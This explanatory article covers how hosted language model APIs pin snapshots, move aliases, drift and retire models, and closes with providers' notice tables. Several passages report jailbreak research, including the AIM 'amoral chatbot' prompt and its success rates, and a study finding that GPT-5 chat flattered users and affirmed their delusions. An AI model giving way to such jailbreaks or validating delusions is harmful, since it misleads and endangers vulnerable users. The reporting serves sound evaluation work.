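# Snapshot pinning and deprecation schedules in language model APIs

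## How a hosted model is named, rented and withdrawn

Snapshot pinning means writing software so that it always requests one fixed version of an AI language model. A deprecation schedule is the timetable on which the company selling access to those versions withdraws them. Both terms apply to the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors rent to software developers, a business they run alongside their chat apps. A bank, for example, might use a rented model to sort customer complaints, in software it expects to run unattended for years.

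Developers rent a model through an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another over the internet. The developer's program sends text, a key that identifies the paying account, and the name of a model. The provider's computers run that model on the text and send back an answer. In the sample code in OpenAI's *Error codes*, the request is a single line, with one field for the model's name and one for the input. Customers pay by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists a price of $1.25 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received.

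### Hosted and downloaded models

A language model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's machines, and the customer never receives them. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, explains that the developer can therefore update, restrict or withdraw a hosted model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone with enough computing power can run, alter and share them, and nobody can recall them.

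In one week of August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a downloadable model in two sizes, and a few days later the hosted GPT-5, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI releases its long-awaited flagship model GPT-5*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warns that determined attackers could retrain the downloaded model to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI kept the ability to do both with GPT-5.

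A case from June 2026 illustrates how quickly a provider can withdraw a hosted model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company wrote that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Its other models remained available.

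The order gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. Anthropic considered this one minor. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and no tester had yet found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and that customers were to have Fable 5 back the next day. Anthropic could not have withdrawn and restored the model this way if customers had been running downloaded weights.

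A model may not be withdrawn for everyone at once. Amazon and Google also rent out Claude models on their own cloud platforms and, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, set their own retirement dates. A model that is no longer available through Anthropic's own API may therefore still be available on those platforms.

### Names that stay put and names that move

A provider sells many models at once and replaces them often, so the model name in a request matters. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a date in its name. OpenAI tells developers on its GPT-5 page that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version of the model". Pinning means naming a snapshot in every request. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot without any change to the customer's code.

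The model behind an alias can change without the customer doing anything. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced the alias chat-latest on May 28, 2026 and moved it to a newer snapshot on June 24, August 6 and October 7. A program that requested chat-latest throughout would have run on four versions in a little over four months. OpenAI suggests the alias for trying out improvements and recommends other models for production, meaning software that real users depend on. Anthropic gave similar advice in 2025. According to its *Models overview*, the company moved its aliases to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of release, and recommended specific versions for production.

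A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic used to put dates in its snapshot names and offer dateless aliases, so claude-sonnet-4-5 pointed to claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. It dropped the dates with the 4.6 generation, and claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it "a common misconception" that such names roll forward to newer versions. OpenAI's gpt-5 is an alias in form, but OpenAI lists only one snapshot for it, so in practice the short and dated names have led to the same model.

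All of this concerns developers, since people who used GPT-5 in ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer app, had no fixed version to keep. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the product as several models behind a router, which picks a model for each question and which OpenAI kept training on users' behaviour.

### The life of gpt-5-2025-08-07

OpenAI published that system card, its safety report on the model, on August 7, 2025, the date in the snapshot's name. The model went on sale to developers in three sizes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, and gpt-5-2025-08-07 was the full-sized one. For the next ten months it was what OpenAI calls "active", meaning on sale with no announced end date. During that time OpenAI began to describe GPT-5 as its "previous" model and to recommend GPT-5.1, whose snapshot is dated November 13, 2025, but customers who had pinned the August snapshot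 did not have to change anything.

On June 11, 2026, OpenAI deprecated six snapshots: the full-sized GPT-5, its mini, nano and pro versions, and two reasoning models from earlier in 2025, o3 and o3-pro. Deprecation is a provider's announcement that it will withdraw a model on a stated date, and the model keeps working until then. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for all six. Shutdown, which Anthropic calls retirement, is the date from which requests to the model fail. The time between deprecation and retirement is the notice period. Here it is six months, the minimum OpenAI promises for its main models in ordinary circumstances, while Anthropic promises 60 days.

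The snapshot is due to shut down 491 days, a little over 16 months, after the date in its name. The notice period makes up 183 of those days, more than a third of the total.

OpenAI's recommended replacement changed twice during those six months. In *Clarification needed*, a June 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a participant copied out the company's list, which then had gpt-5.5 as the replacement. By August OpenAI was recommending gpt-5.6-sol, released on July 9, and it now recommends gpt-6.1-sol, released on September 29. Neither was generally available when OpenAI gave notice. Customers who moved promptly in June therefore moved to a model that is no longer the recommended replacement. Anyone who wanted to go straight to gpt-6.1-sol had at most about ten weeks to test it.

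The customer who opened that thread ran a high-volume sorting task on gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 and asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would outlive the dated snapshot. Another participant answered that the alias was only a pointer to the dated model. OpenAI's current list supports this answer. It shows the same shutdown date for gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini as for the snapshots behind them, so switching to the alias gains no time. The customer also said that OpenAI's notice gave the shutdown date as December 10, a day earlier than the date on the website. Anyone still using these models would be safer planning for the earlier date.

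A request that names gpt-5-2025-08-07 gets an answer through the model's last day of service and should get an error after the shutdown. An earlier retirement suggests what that error will look like. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-32k-0314 on June 6, 2025, and four days later a developer posted the resulting error in *Open AI model gpt-4-32k-0314 can not be accessed* (2025). It was a 404, the web's standard code for something not found, with the label "model_not_found" and a message that the model "does not exist or you do not have access to it". It didn't mention a retirement or a replacement. The developer, for whom the model had worked well for a month, asked whether OpenAI had removed it, although OpenAI had announced the shutdown a year before. Anthropic's API also returns a 404 in response to requests for retired models.

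Retrying a request won't bring back a withdrawn model, though it can help when a server is overloaded. A developer has to change the model name in the code and check that the software still works with the replacement. OpenAI lets programs look up a model's "shutdown_date" through the API, so developers can learn the date in advance. OpenAI also writes that, in some cases, a developer may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, so the date strictly marks the end of access through the standard API.

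### Why providers withdraw models

Customers would often prefer to keep using a model that works, but Anthropic retires models, mainly because of cost. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep retired models' weights in storage, but wrote that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grows "roughly linearly" with the number it serves. It repeated this point about cost in a later post about one retired model, Claude Opus 3, and added that it would ideally keep every model available indefinitely.

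Anthropic gives no figures for this, but the claim is plausible. A provider has to keep a hosted model loaded on expensive chips even when few customers still use it, and those chips could be serving a newer model. Anthropic gives the same reason when it writes that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". Its status table lists 18 models that are still available and seven that it retired during 2026. If it had kept those seven, and each cost about as much to maintain as the others, the part of its costs that depends on the number of models would be nearly 40% higher. This estimate is rough, since large models cost more to run than small ones, but it explains why no provider lets its list of models grow indefinitely.

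OpenAI gives other reasons. When it announced a large batch of retirements in April 2026, it said it wanted to improve reliability and help developers choose the right model. For a batch in September 2025, it also mentioned declining usage. The June 2026 entry that covers gpt-5-2025-08-07 has no explanation of its own.

Both companies introduce their schedules with the same fairly general appeal to safety, saying that they retire older models as they launch "safer and more capable" ones. The phrase describes the replacements, and neither company says in its general policy that a particular old model has become too dangerous to leave running. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice periods when "safety or compliance concerns" require it. Usually, though, a model described as less safe than its successor stays on sale until the provider chooses to announce its retirement, and then for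 the whole notice period.

Some of a model's protection is in its weights, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Providers also run safeguard classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and block harmful ones. Anthropic states that its safety classifiers can change while the weights under a given name stay fixed. A provider can therefore put a better filter in front of an old snapshot, but it cannot train that snapshot to refuse something new, because retraining would change the weights and create a different snapshot. A jailbreak that works on the old weights will keep working until the provider withdraws the snapshot, unless a filter catches it.

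A pinned model behaves the same from day to day, which keeps customers' software stable. It also keeps the model's weaknesses, including any way someone has found around its refusals, available to anyone who can open an account. How long a provider should keep old snapshots available depends on how much weaker they are than newer ones and how much their users would lose if they were withdrawn.

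## What a pinned snapshot keeps fixed and what can still change

Pinning a snapshot fixes the model's weights at most. Software that uses the snapshot can still behave differently next month if the serving stack changes. The serving stack is everything around the weights that affects an answer, including hardware, numerical precision, hidden instructions, default settings and filters. Even if the weights and serving stack stay the same, the output can differ, since a model may give two different answers to the same request on the same afternoon.

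### What providers promise

Anthropic writes that it doesn't update the "weights or configuration" behind an existing model name, including undated names such as claude-opus-4-6. It doesn't define "configuration", so it is unclear what the word covers beyond the weights. The commitment excludes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which is the code that picks each token from the model's probabilities. According to Anthropic, customers who see a stable model behave differently should suspect an infrastructure update first, although it describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor.

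The promise sounded stronger in September 2025, when Anthropic told developers that models with the same snapshot date "are identical across all platforms and do not change". Some of its customers had just spent a month getting worse answers from models whose snapshot dates had not changed.

OpenAI's *Chat Latest* states that the snapshot behind the alias chat-latest "will be regularly updated", and OpenAI changed it again on November 24, 2026. The description of the alias has also changed, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model available to certain paying subscribers by August. A name that includes a version number can also point to different snapshots over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Chat* describes a model name that points to whichever GPT-5.1 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses.

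### Same weights, different service

In August and early September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving stack worsened the output of several Claude models. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), describes one bug that degraded responses to a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, with more requests affected from August 29. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 between August 26 and September 5, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3.

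In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic raised the count to three bugs and blamed infrastructure alone. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that developers thought the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware was part of the problem. Some requests went to misconfigured servers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 at the peak.

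The incident log lists the Claude API among the affected services, so a customer who pinned claude-sonnet-4-20250514 in every request could still get some degraded answers. Nothing in the customer's code or the model's name would have revealed the fault, and Anthropic said that users' reports helped it find the bugs.

A bug fix can also change a model's results while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations, which was sensible because image results from those three days no longer reflected how the models performed.

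Providers can also withdraw a setting. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. The model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the probability of choosing token i at temperature T is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.1. Developers who want repeatable answers therefore set the temperature close to zero.

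The October 21, 2026 version of Anthropic's API removes temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, for every model and returns an error if a request includes any of them. Earlier versions reject only unusual values, and only for Claude Mythos Preview and models from Claude 4.7 onward. A developer who needs to run claude-opus-4-6 at a temperature of zero therefore has to pin an older API version as well as the model, even though the model's weights are the same in both versions.

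Some changes affect only a provider's own apps. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem*, a blog post by ice-ice-bear (2026), summarises Anthropic's explanation for a month of complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code. The causes were a changed default, a caching bug and a line of hidden instructions that lowered test scores by 3%. All three were in the products Anthropic builds on its models, not in the API.

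### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Drift is a change over time in the behavior of the model behind an unchanged name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, all then available through OpenAI's API, to see how much a customer might notice when an alias moves. They sent each snapshot the same questions at a temperature of 0.1 and left OpenAI's hidden instructions at their default.

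| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counts "happy numbers" correctly (500 questions) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Writes code that runs as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Same code with the surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |
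| Answers sensitive questions directly (100 questions) | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Same questions inside a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

(A number is "happy" if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1.)

The two models often moved in opposite directions, so a customer couldn't have predicted the update's effect from either model's general reputation. GPT-4's results on other tests were also mixed. It answered 97.6% of opinion-poll questions before the update and 22.1% after, and its score on a US medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%. In a program that searches Wikipedia to answer multi-step questions, its share of exactly right answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March snapshot had repeatedly failed to follow the format the program expected.

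The jailbreak was AIM, short for "always intelligent and Machiavellian", then the most popular prompt on a website that collected jailbreaks. It tells a story and asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. The figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of jailbreak attempts that got a direct answer. OpenAI's update to GPT-4 cut the rate by more than half, while GPT-3.5 remained almost defenceless against it. One well-known prompt can't show whether newer snapshots resist jailbreaks better in general. But customers who stayed on the March version of GPT-4 for its performance on prime numbers also kept a model that answered this jailbreak directly in 78% of attempts.

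The changes in behaviour behind these results don't necessarily mean that GPT-4 became less capable. In the prime-number test, Chen and colleagues asked the models to think step by step. The March version of GPT-4 did so, writing 638 characters on average, while the June version mostly wrote only "No", averaging four characters. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so roughly three-quarters of the 33-point fall came from the June version no longer showing its working. The June version also called almost every number composite. Half the numbers in the test were composite, so a model that always gives that answer scores 50% without doing any arithmetic.

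The code test supports the objection even more strongly. The June version of GPT-4 wrapped its programs in the quotation marks that chat apps use to display code, which stopped the programs from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, its success rate was 70%, compared with 52% in March. It had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. Another test asked for a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, and GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer.

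The objection is right about capability, but it doesn't help the customer much. Software that runs whatever code the model returns would have gone from working half the time to working a tenth of the time, even if the model had become better at programming. Avoiding such failures is the reason to pin a snapshot. The results also don't show that a snapshot changes by itself, since the March and June versions were different snapshots and a customer who had pinned the March version would have seen no change.

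### One API name in August and October 2025

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found a large change in gpt-5-chat-latest while its name stayed the same. OpenAI described this name as an alias pointing to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT. The researchers had another language model, Kimi K2, play a trusting user open to strange ideas and hold a 20-turn conversation from each of 14 opening messages. The openings included vaccine conspiracies, signs of mania and homemade scientific theories.

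Kirgis and colleagues ran their conversations in early October 2025. A grader then scored each reply for four helpful behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They compared the scores with results on the same 14 openings from SpiralBench, an existing test, from shortly after GPT-5's launch in August. In August the model scored about ten times higher for harmful behaviour than for helpful behaviour. In October it scored higher for helpful behaviour, by a similar ratio.

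A reversal this large is hard to dismiss, particularly since ChatGPT-4o, tested the same way, scored about the same in both months. If the procedure had caused the difference, ChatGPT-4o's scores should have changed too. The exact size of the reversal is less certain, because the study had only 14 conversations per month and the comparison relies on one automated grader. Human graders also scored the October conversations, and by their scores helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by about 2.6 to 1.

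The behaviour change that Kirgis and colleagues observed probably came from a change in the model version. OpenAI had documented the model name as a moving pointer, as they note in an appendix, and the obvious explanation is that OpenAI moved it. Their conclusion that safety testing is "practically for naught" when behaviour can change like this while the version stays the same therefore goes too far. They avoided this problem in their automated grader by using the dated GPT-5 snapshot from August 7, which gave them a fixed standard for measuring the changing model, at least until the snapshot's shutdown.

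In one comparison, ChatGPT-4o scored about 40 times higher for suggesting outside help in the ChatGPT app than through the API, although OpenAI presented the two as using the same models. Hidden instructions, safety filters and routing could all contribute to such a gap, but an outsider can't rule out that the weights differed too.

### How an outsider can detect a change

Customers can't inspect a hosted model's weights, so they have to infer changes from its answers, usually with a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the weights are the same as they were at an earlier date, and the tester rejects it if the new answers would be very unlikely under that assumption. Because the test compares distributions of outputs, which a change in the serving stack can also shift, a positive result shows that something changed but not what.

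A single different answer doesn't show that anything has changed, because outputs vary even when nothing has. Some of this variation is deliberate, since the model chooses its tokens partly at random when the temperature is above zero. The rest comes from the hardware. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic for each request in it. Successive requests may also run on different chips. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that even the probabilities behind its first token fluctuated around an average.

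Their method makes use of those probabilities. Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability of each of the most likely next tokens, which carries far more information than the chosen token alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Send the same very short prompt several times in each of two periods, and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities.
2. For each token, average the log probabilities within each period. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
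3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average those differences over all tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
4. Pool the readings, shuffle them into two random groups many times, and recalculate S each time. The share of shuffles with an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

For example, suppose a tester takes four readings before a suspected change and four after, and the model returns only two candidate tokens.

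| Token | Readings before | Average | Readings after | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.49, −0.50, −0.50, −0.51 | −0.50 | −0.59, −0.60, −0.60, −0.61 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "The" | −1.19, −1.20, −1.20, −1.21 | −1.20 | −0.99, −1.00, −1.00, −1.01 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

In ordinary probabilities, "Hello" has gone from about 61% to 55% and "The" from 30% to 37%, a change a user would hardly notice. S is the average of 0.10 and 0.20, or 0.15. Only two of the 70 ways to divide eight readings into two groups of four give an S that large: the real division and the same division with "before" and "after" swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, so the tester rejects the null hypothesis at the usual 5% threshold. With three readings per period there would be only 20 divisions, and the p-value could never fall below 0.10, however large the change. Chauvin and colleagues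 used ten readings per period.

### Cost, sensitivity and results on live APIs

To find out how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues altered five downloadable models in 58 ways each, by retraining them slightly, deleting some weights or adding noise. The method could detect a single step of ordinary retraining on a single conversation. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a lighter form of retraining that adds a small set of extra weights.

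Accuracy here is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 and a test based on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, but their error ranges overlap, so tracking may not be much more accurate. It is much cheaper, though. At GPT-4.1's prices, one reading an hour for a year costs $0.14, against $332 for the algebra questions.

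They had to be much more cautious on live APIs, where they monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider) every hour for more than four months. At the 5% threshold, hourly tests would produce more than 200 false alarms a day. They therefore compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The change in the worked example, with an S of 0.15, would not have qualified, so the sensitivity they achieved in the laboratory doesn't apply to the live monitoring.

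Even so, they found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. All but three involved models with public weights, where customers might expect the most stability. They asked four companies about earlier findings. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

They tracked 19 endpoints on OpenAI's own API for a combined 6.9 years and found no changes. At the average rate for all providers, they would have expected about six. This is decent evidence that OpenAI keeps its models stable, at least against large changes, but with so little data, the true rate could still be as high as about one change per endpoint every two years.

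In 2025, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned log probabilities. The follow-up paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes a method that needs only the output tokens. It looks for "border inputs", which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At a temperature of zero, when one token is clearly the most likely, the model picks it every time, and a tiny change to the weights usually makes no visible difference. When two tokens are nearly tied, small fluctuations in the hardware make the output flip between them, and even a tiny change to the weights can make the model consistently pick one.

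To find border inputs, the tester sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester records 50 answers to each, and later checks for a change by collecting three new answers to each of five prompts. Several prompts are necessary because a prompt with two exactly tied tokens would still produce the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. All five would do so by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

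Daily checks of 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints over 23 days detected eight lasting changes, one of which is explained by the provider's own records. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion, so customers who kept requesting the old model by its full name got different weights.

Both methods depend on features that providers are now removing. GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities and accepts no custom temperature, and Anthropic's new API version has no temperature setting for any model. Outsiders can still compare ordinary answers, but when Chauvin and colleagues tested a method that does this in 2025, it cost $146 a year per endpoint and scored only 0.670 for accuracy. Customers of some of the newest models can therefore verify less for themselves than customers of GPT-4.1 could.

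### Comparing a model with itself first

Detecting a change doesn't show customers whether it matters to them. To find out, they have to compare behaviour, as Chen and colleagues did, and they can easily mistake noise for drift. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes a check borrowed from laboratory practice, the null test. The tester puts the same questions to the same model twice and compares the two sets of answers. Because the model hasn't changed, any difference is noise, and a later difference has to be clearly larger to count as drift.

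Kaplan tried this on 40 combinations of model and settings, all built from two small downloadable models. One set of 180 questions measured whether a model turns down chances to gain more resources or power than its task requires. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between two runs of the same model. The difference looked statistically significant in two of the 40 cases, the number expected from chance alone at the 5% level.

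The null test also lets us calculate the smallest change a test can reliably detect. Kaplan defines this as the change the test would catch 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the 180 questions, it ranged from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. For a set of 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points, so a model could become noticeably more willing to help with them without this test detecting it. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many independent questions.

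Kaplan retrained one version of a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and another only on good advice. The two behaved almost identically with step-by-step reasoning on, but with it off, the first gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often. Switching reasoning off didn't change the weights, so a provider could substantially alter the behaviour of a model like this by changing its default reasoning setting, without touching the snapshot.

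Kaplan caused the drift in these experiments by retraining, and did not test a provider's hosted snapshots. His standards are still useful for judging the earlier studies, which he criticises for not stating how small a change they could detect. Chen and colleagues partly met these standards by giving the opinion poll to each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. They found that 2.8% of answers changed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between March and June, so the drift between versions is real. Kirgis and colleagues report no such repeat for ChatGPT-5, so the noise in their comparison is unknown, although a complete reversal is large enough to detect even with a lot of noise.

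If Kaplan's precision for 35 harmful requests also applied to the 100 questions that Chen and colleagues used, the smallest detectable change in the jailbreak figures would be roughly 7 to 14 percentage points. GPT-4's fall from 78% to 31% is far larger than that, but GPT-3.5's fall from 100% to 96% is too small to distinguish from no change.

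## How much notice providers give and how long snapshots last

Providers eventually retire even snapshots that never drift. The main providers publish rules on how much warning they give, and enough dates for customers to check whether they follow those rules. Anthropic has always given at least the notice it now promises. OpenAI, Amazon and Google have each failed to follow their own rules at least once.

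### The published rules

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and at least three months for image models and "specialized variants", such as versions tuned for chat or coding. Models with "preview" in their names may get much less, "such as 2 weeks". All these minimums apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, a third of OpenAI's main figure. It also lists an earliest planned retirement date for each active model, about a year after release. The entry for Claude Opus 4.6 is "Not sooner than February 5, 2027". These dates are listed under "Tentative retirement date", so a cautious customer would treat them as plans rather than commitments. Once the date has passed, a customer can count only on the 60 days' notice. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached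 its date on October 15, 2026. It is still on sale, but Anthropic could announce its retirement at any time.

Microsoft, which sells models from many companies on its Foundry platform, sets a retirement date as soon as a model becomes generally available, normally 18 months later. It emails customers at least 60 days before that date, or 30 days for preview models. It waits until 90 to 120 days before retirement to name the official replacement, because a better model might appear in the meantime. OpenAI's changing recommendations for GPT-5 customers suggest that waiting is sensible, though it leaves customers less time to test the replacement.

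AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has two sets of rules for retiring models on its Bedrock platform. *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers models launched before September 7, 2026. These stay available for at least 12 months, and customers get at least six months' notice before a model is retired. The model's provider may charge more during the second half of that notice period. *Model lifecycle* covers newer models and replaces the 12-month minimum with terms listed for each model. Customers still get six months' notice for most of these models, but only 45 days for some.

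Google's rules for its Gemini models are looser. According to a Google note quoted by a developer on Hacker News, the listed shutdown dates are the earliest possible ones, and Google will give the exact date "with advance notice". The note doesn't specify how much. For preview models, a reply in the Google forum thread *Vertex AI generative models return 404 NOT_FOUND* quotes a minimum of two weeks' notice.

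| Seller | Minimum notice | Minimum life | What happens at the end | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; possibly 2 weeks for previews | None stated | Requests fail | Dedicated capacity in some cases |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | "Not sooner than" date, about a year after release | Requests fail | No general offer |
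| Google (Gemini API) | Unspecified; 2 weeks for previews | "Earliest possible" shutdown date | Requests fail or go to a newer model | None stated |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Normally 18 months, 12 for some models | Automatic upgrade for standard deployments, unless the customer opts out; otherwise requests fail | None |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched before September 7, 2026 | 6 months | 12 months | Requests fail | Private arrangement with the model's maker |
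| Amazon Bedrock, newer models | 6 months or 45 days | Set for each model, if at all | Requests fail | Private arrangement with the model's maker |
| Mistral and DeepSeek models on Foundry and Bedrock, xAI models on Foundry | As the platform's rules | As the platform's rules, unless the maker sets a shorter one | As the platform's rules | As the platform's rules |

The last row covers only models as sold by Microsoft and AWS, and the three makers' own APIs can have different dates. The two platforms can also retire the same model at different times. A version of Microsoft's schedule from about June 2026 listed DeepSeek-R1 for retirement on August 13, 2026, while AWS plans to keep it until March 30, 2027. DeepSeek has published the model's weights, so customers can keep running it themselves after both dates.

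Smaller resellers may give much less notice. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* sets a 14-day notice period, though the company may adjust it to match the schedules of model makers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Databricks gives 30 or 90 days.

The meaning of "deprecated" varies by platform. OpenAI and Anthropic use it for models that still work, while DigitalOcean uses it for models that have already been removed. Microsoft uses the word in both senses. In its documentation, a deprecated model still works for existing customers, but in its API data, "Deprecated" means retired, and "Deprecating" marks a model that is due to be retired. A program that checked only for "Deprecated" would therefore warn its users after the model had stopped working.

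### Anthropic's record

The notice periods and service lives below come from the dates in Anthropic's deprecation history. Service life is counted from the date in the snapshot's name, which is usually a little before the model went on sale, so actual service lives are usually slightly shorter.

| Model | Notice given | Retirement | Notice (days) | Service life (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | Jan 21, 2025 | Jul 21, 2025 | 181 | 17 |
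| Claude Opus 3 | Jun 30, 2025 | Jan 5, 2026 | 189 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) | Aug 13, 2025 | Oct 28, 2025 | 76 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024) | Aug 13, 2025 | Oct 28, 2025 | 76 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Oct 28, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 114 | 12 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Dec 19, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 62 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Feb 19, 2026 | Apr 20, 2026 | 60 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Apr 14, 2026 | Jun 15, 2026 | 62 | 13 |
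| Claude Opus 4.1 | Jun 5, 2026 | Aug 5, 2026 | 61 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 30, 2026 | Nov 30, 2026 | 61 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 23, 2026 | Jan 22, 2027 | 60 | 15 |

Claude 2 and 2.1 were retired alongside Sonnet 3, also with 181 days' notice. Every model that Anthropic has deprecated in 2026 with a retirement date got 60 to 62 days, so customers should now plan for the minimum. The half-year notices of early 2025 look like exceptions rather than part of a steady decline, since Anthropic's first batch, Claude 1 and Claude Instant in September 2024, got 63 days.

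The typical service life in the table is a little over 14 months. Haiku 3, a small and cheap model, lasted nearly twice as long as Opus 4, and Opus 3 also outlasted most of its successors. No snapshot from 2025 is due to reach 15 months except Haiku 4.5, if it stays on sale beyond the end of the year. A company that takes three months to test and approve a new model would spend at least a fifth of a typical snapshot's life doing so. With 60 days' notice, it would have to start testing a replacement before Anthropic announced the retirement.

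Anthropic defines a deprecated model as one that has a retirement date, but it deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on June 9, 2026 and still lists the model's retirement date as "To be announced". Microsoft describes the model as a "gated research preview", so the promise of 60 days' notice for publicly released models may not cover it.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's snapshots used to last much longer. The dates in this table come from OpenAI's current list and an earlier version of it from sometime between July 23 and August 10, 2026.

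| Snapshot | Notice given | Shutdown | Notice (days) | Service life (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | Sep 26, 2025 | Mar 26, 2026 | 181 | 36 |
| gpt-4-0613 | Apr 22, 2026 | Oct 23, 2026 | 184 | 40 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Apr 22, 2026 | Oct 23, 2026 | 184 | 29 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 92 | 29 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 | 92 | 21 |
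| o3-2025-04-16 | Jun 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 | 183 | 20 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Jun 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 | 183 | 16 |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | Oct 1, 2026 | Apr 1, 2027 | 182 | 17 |
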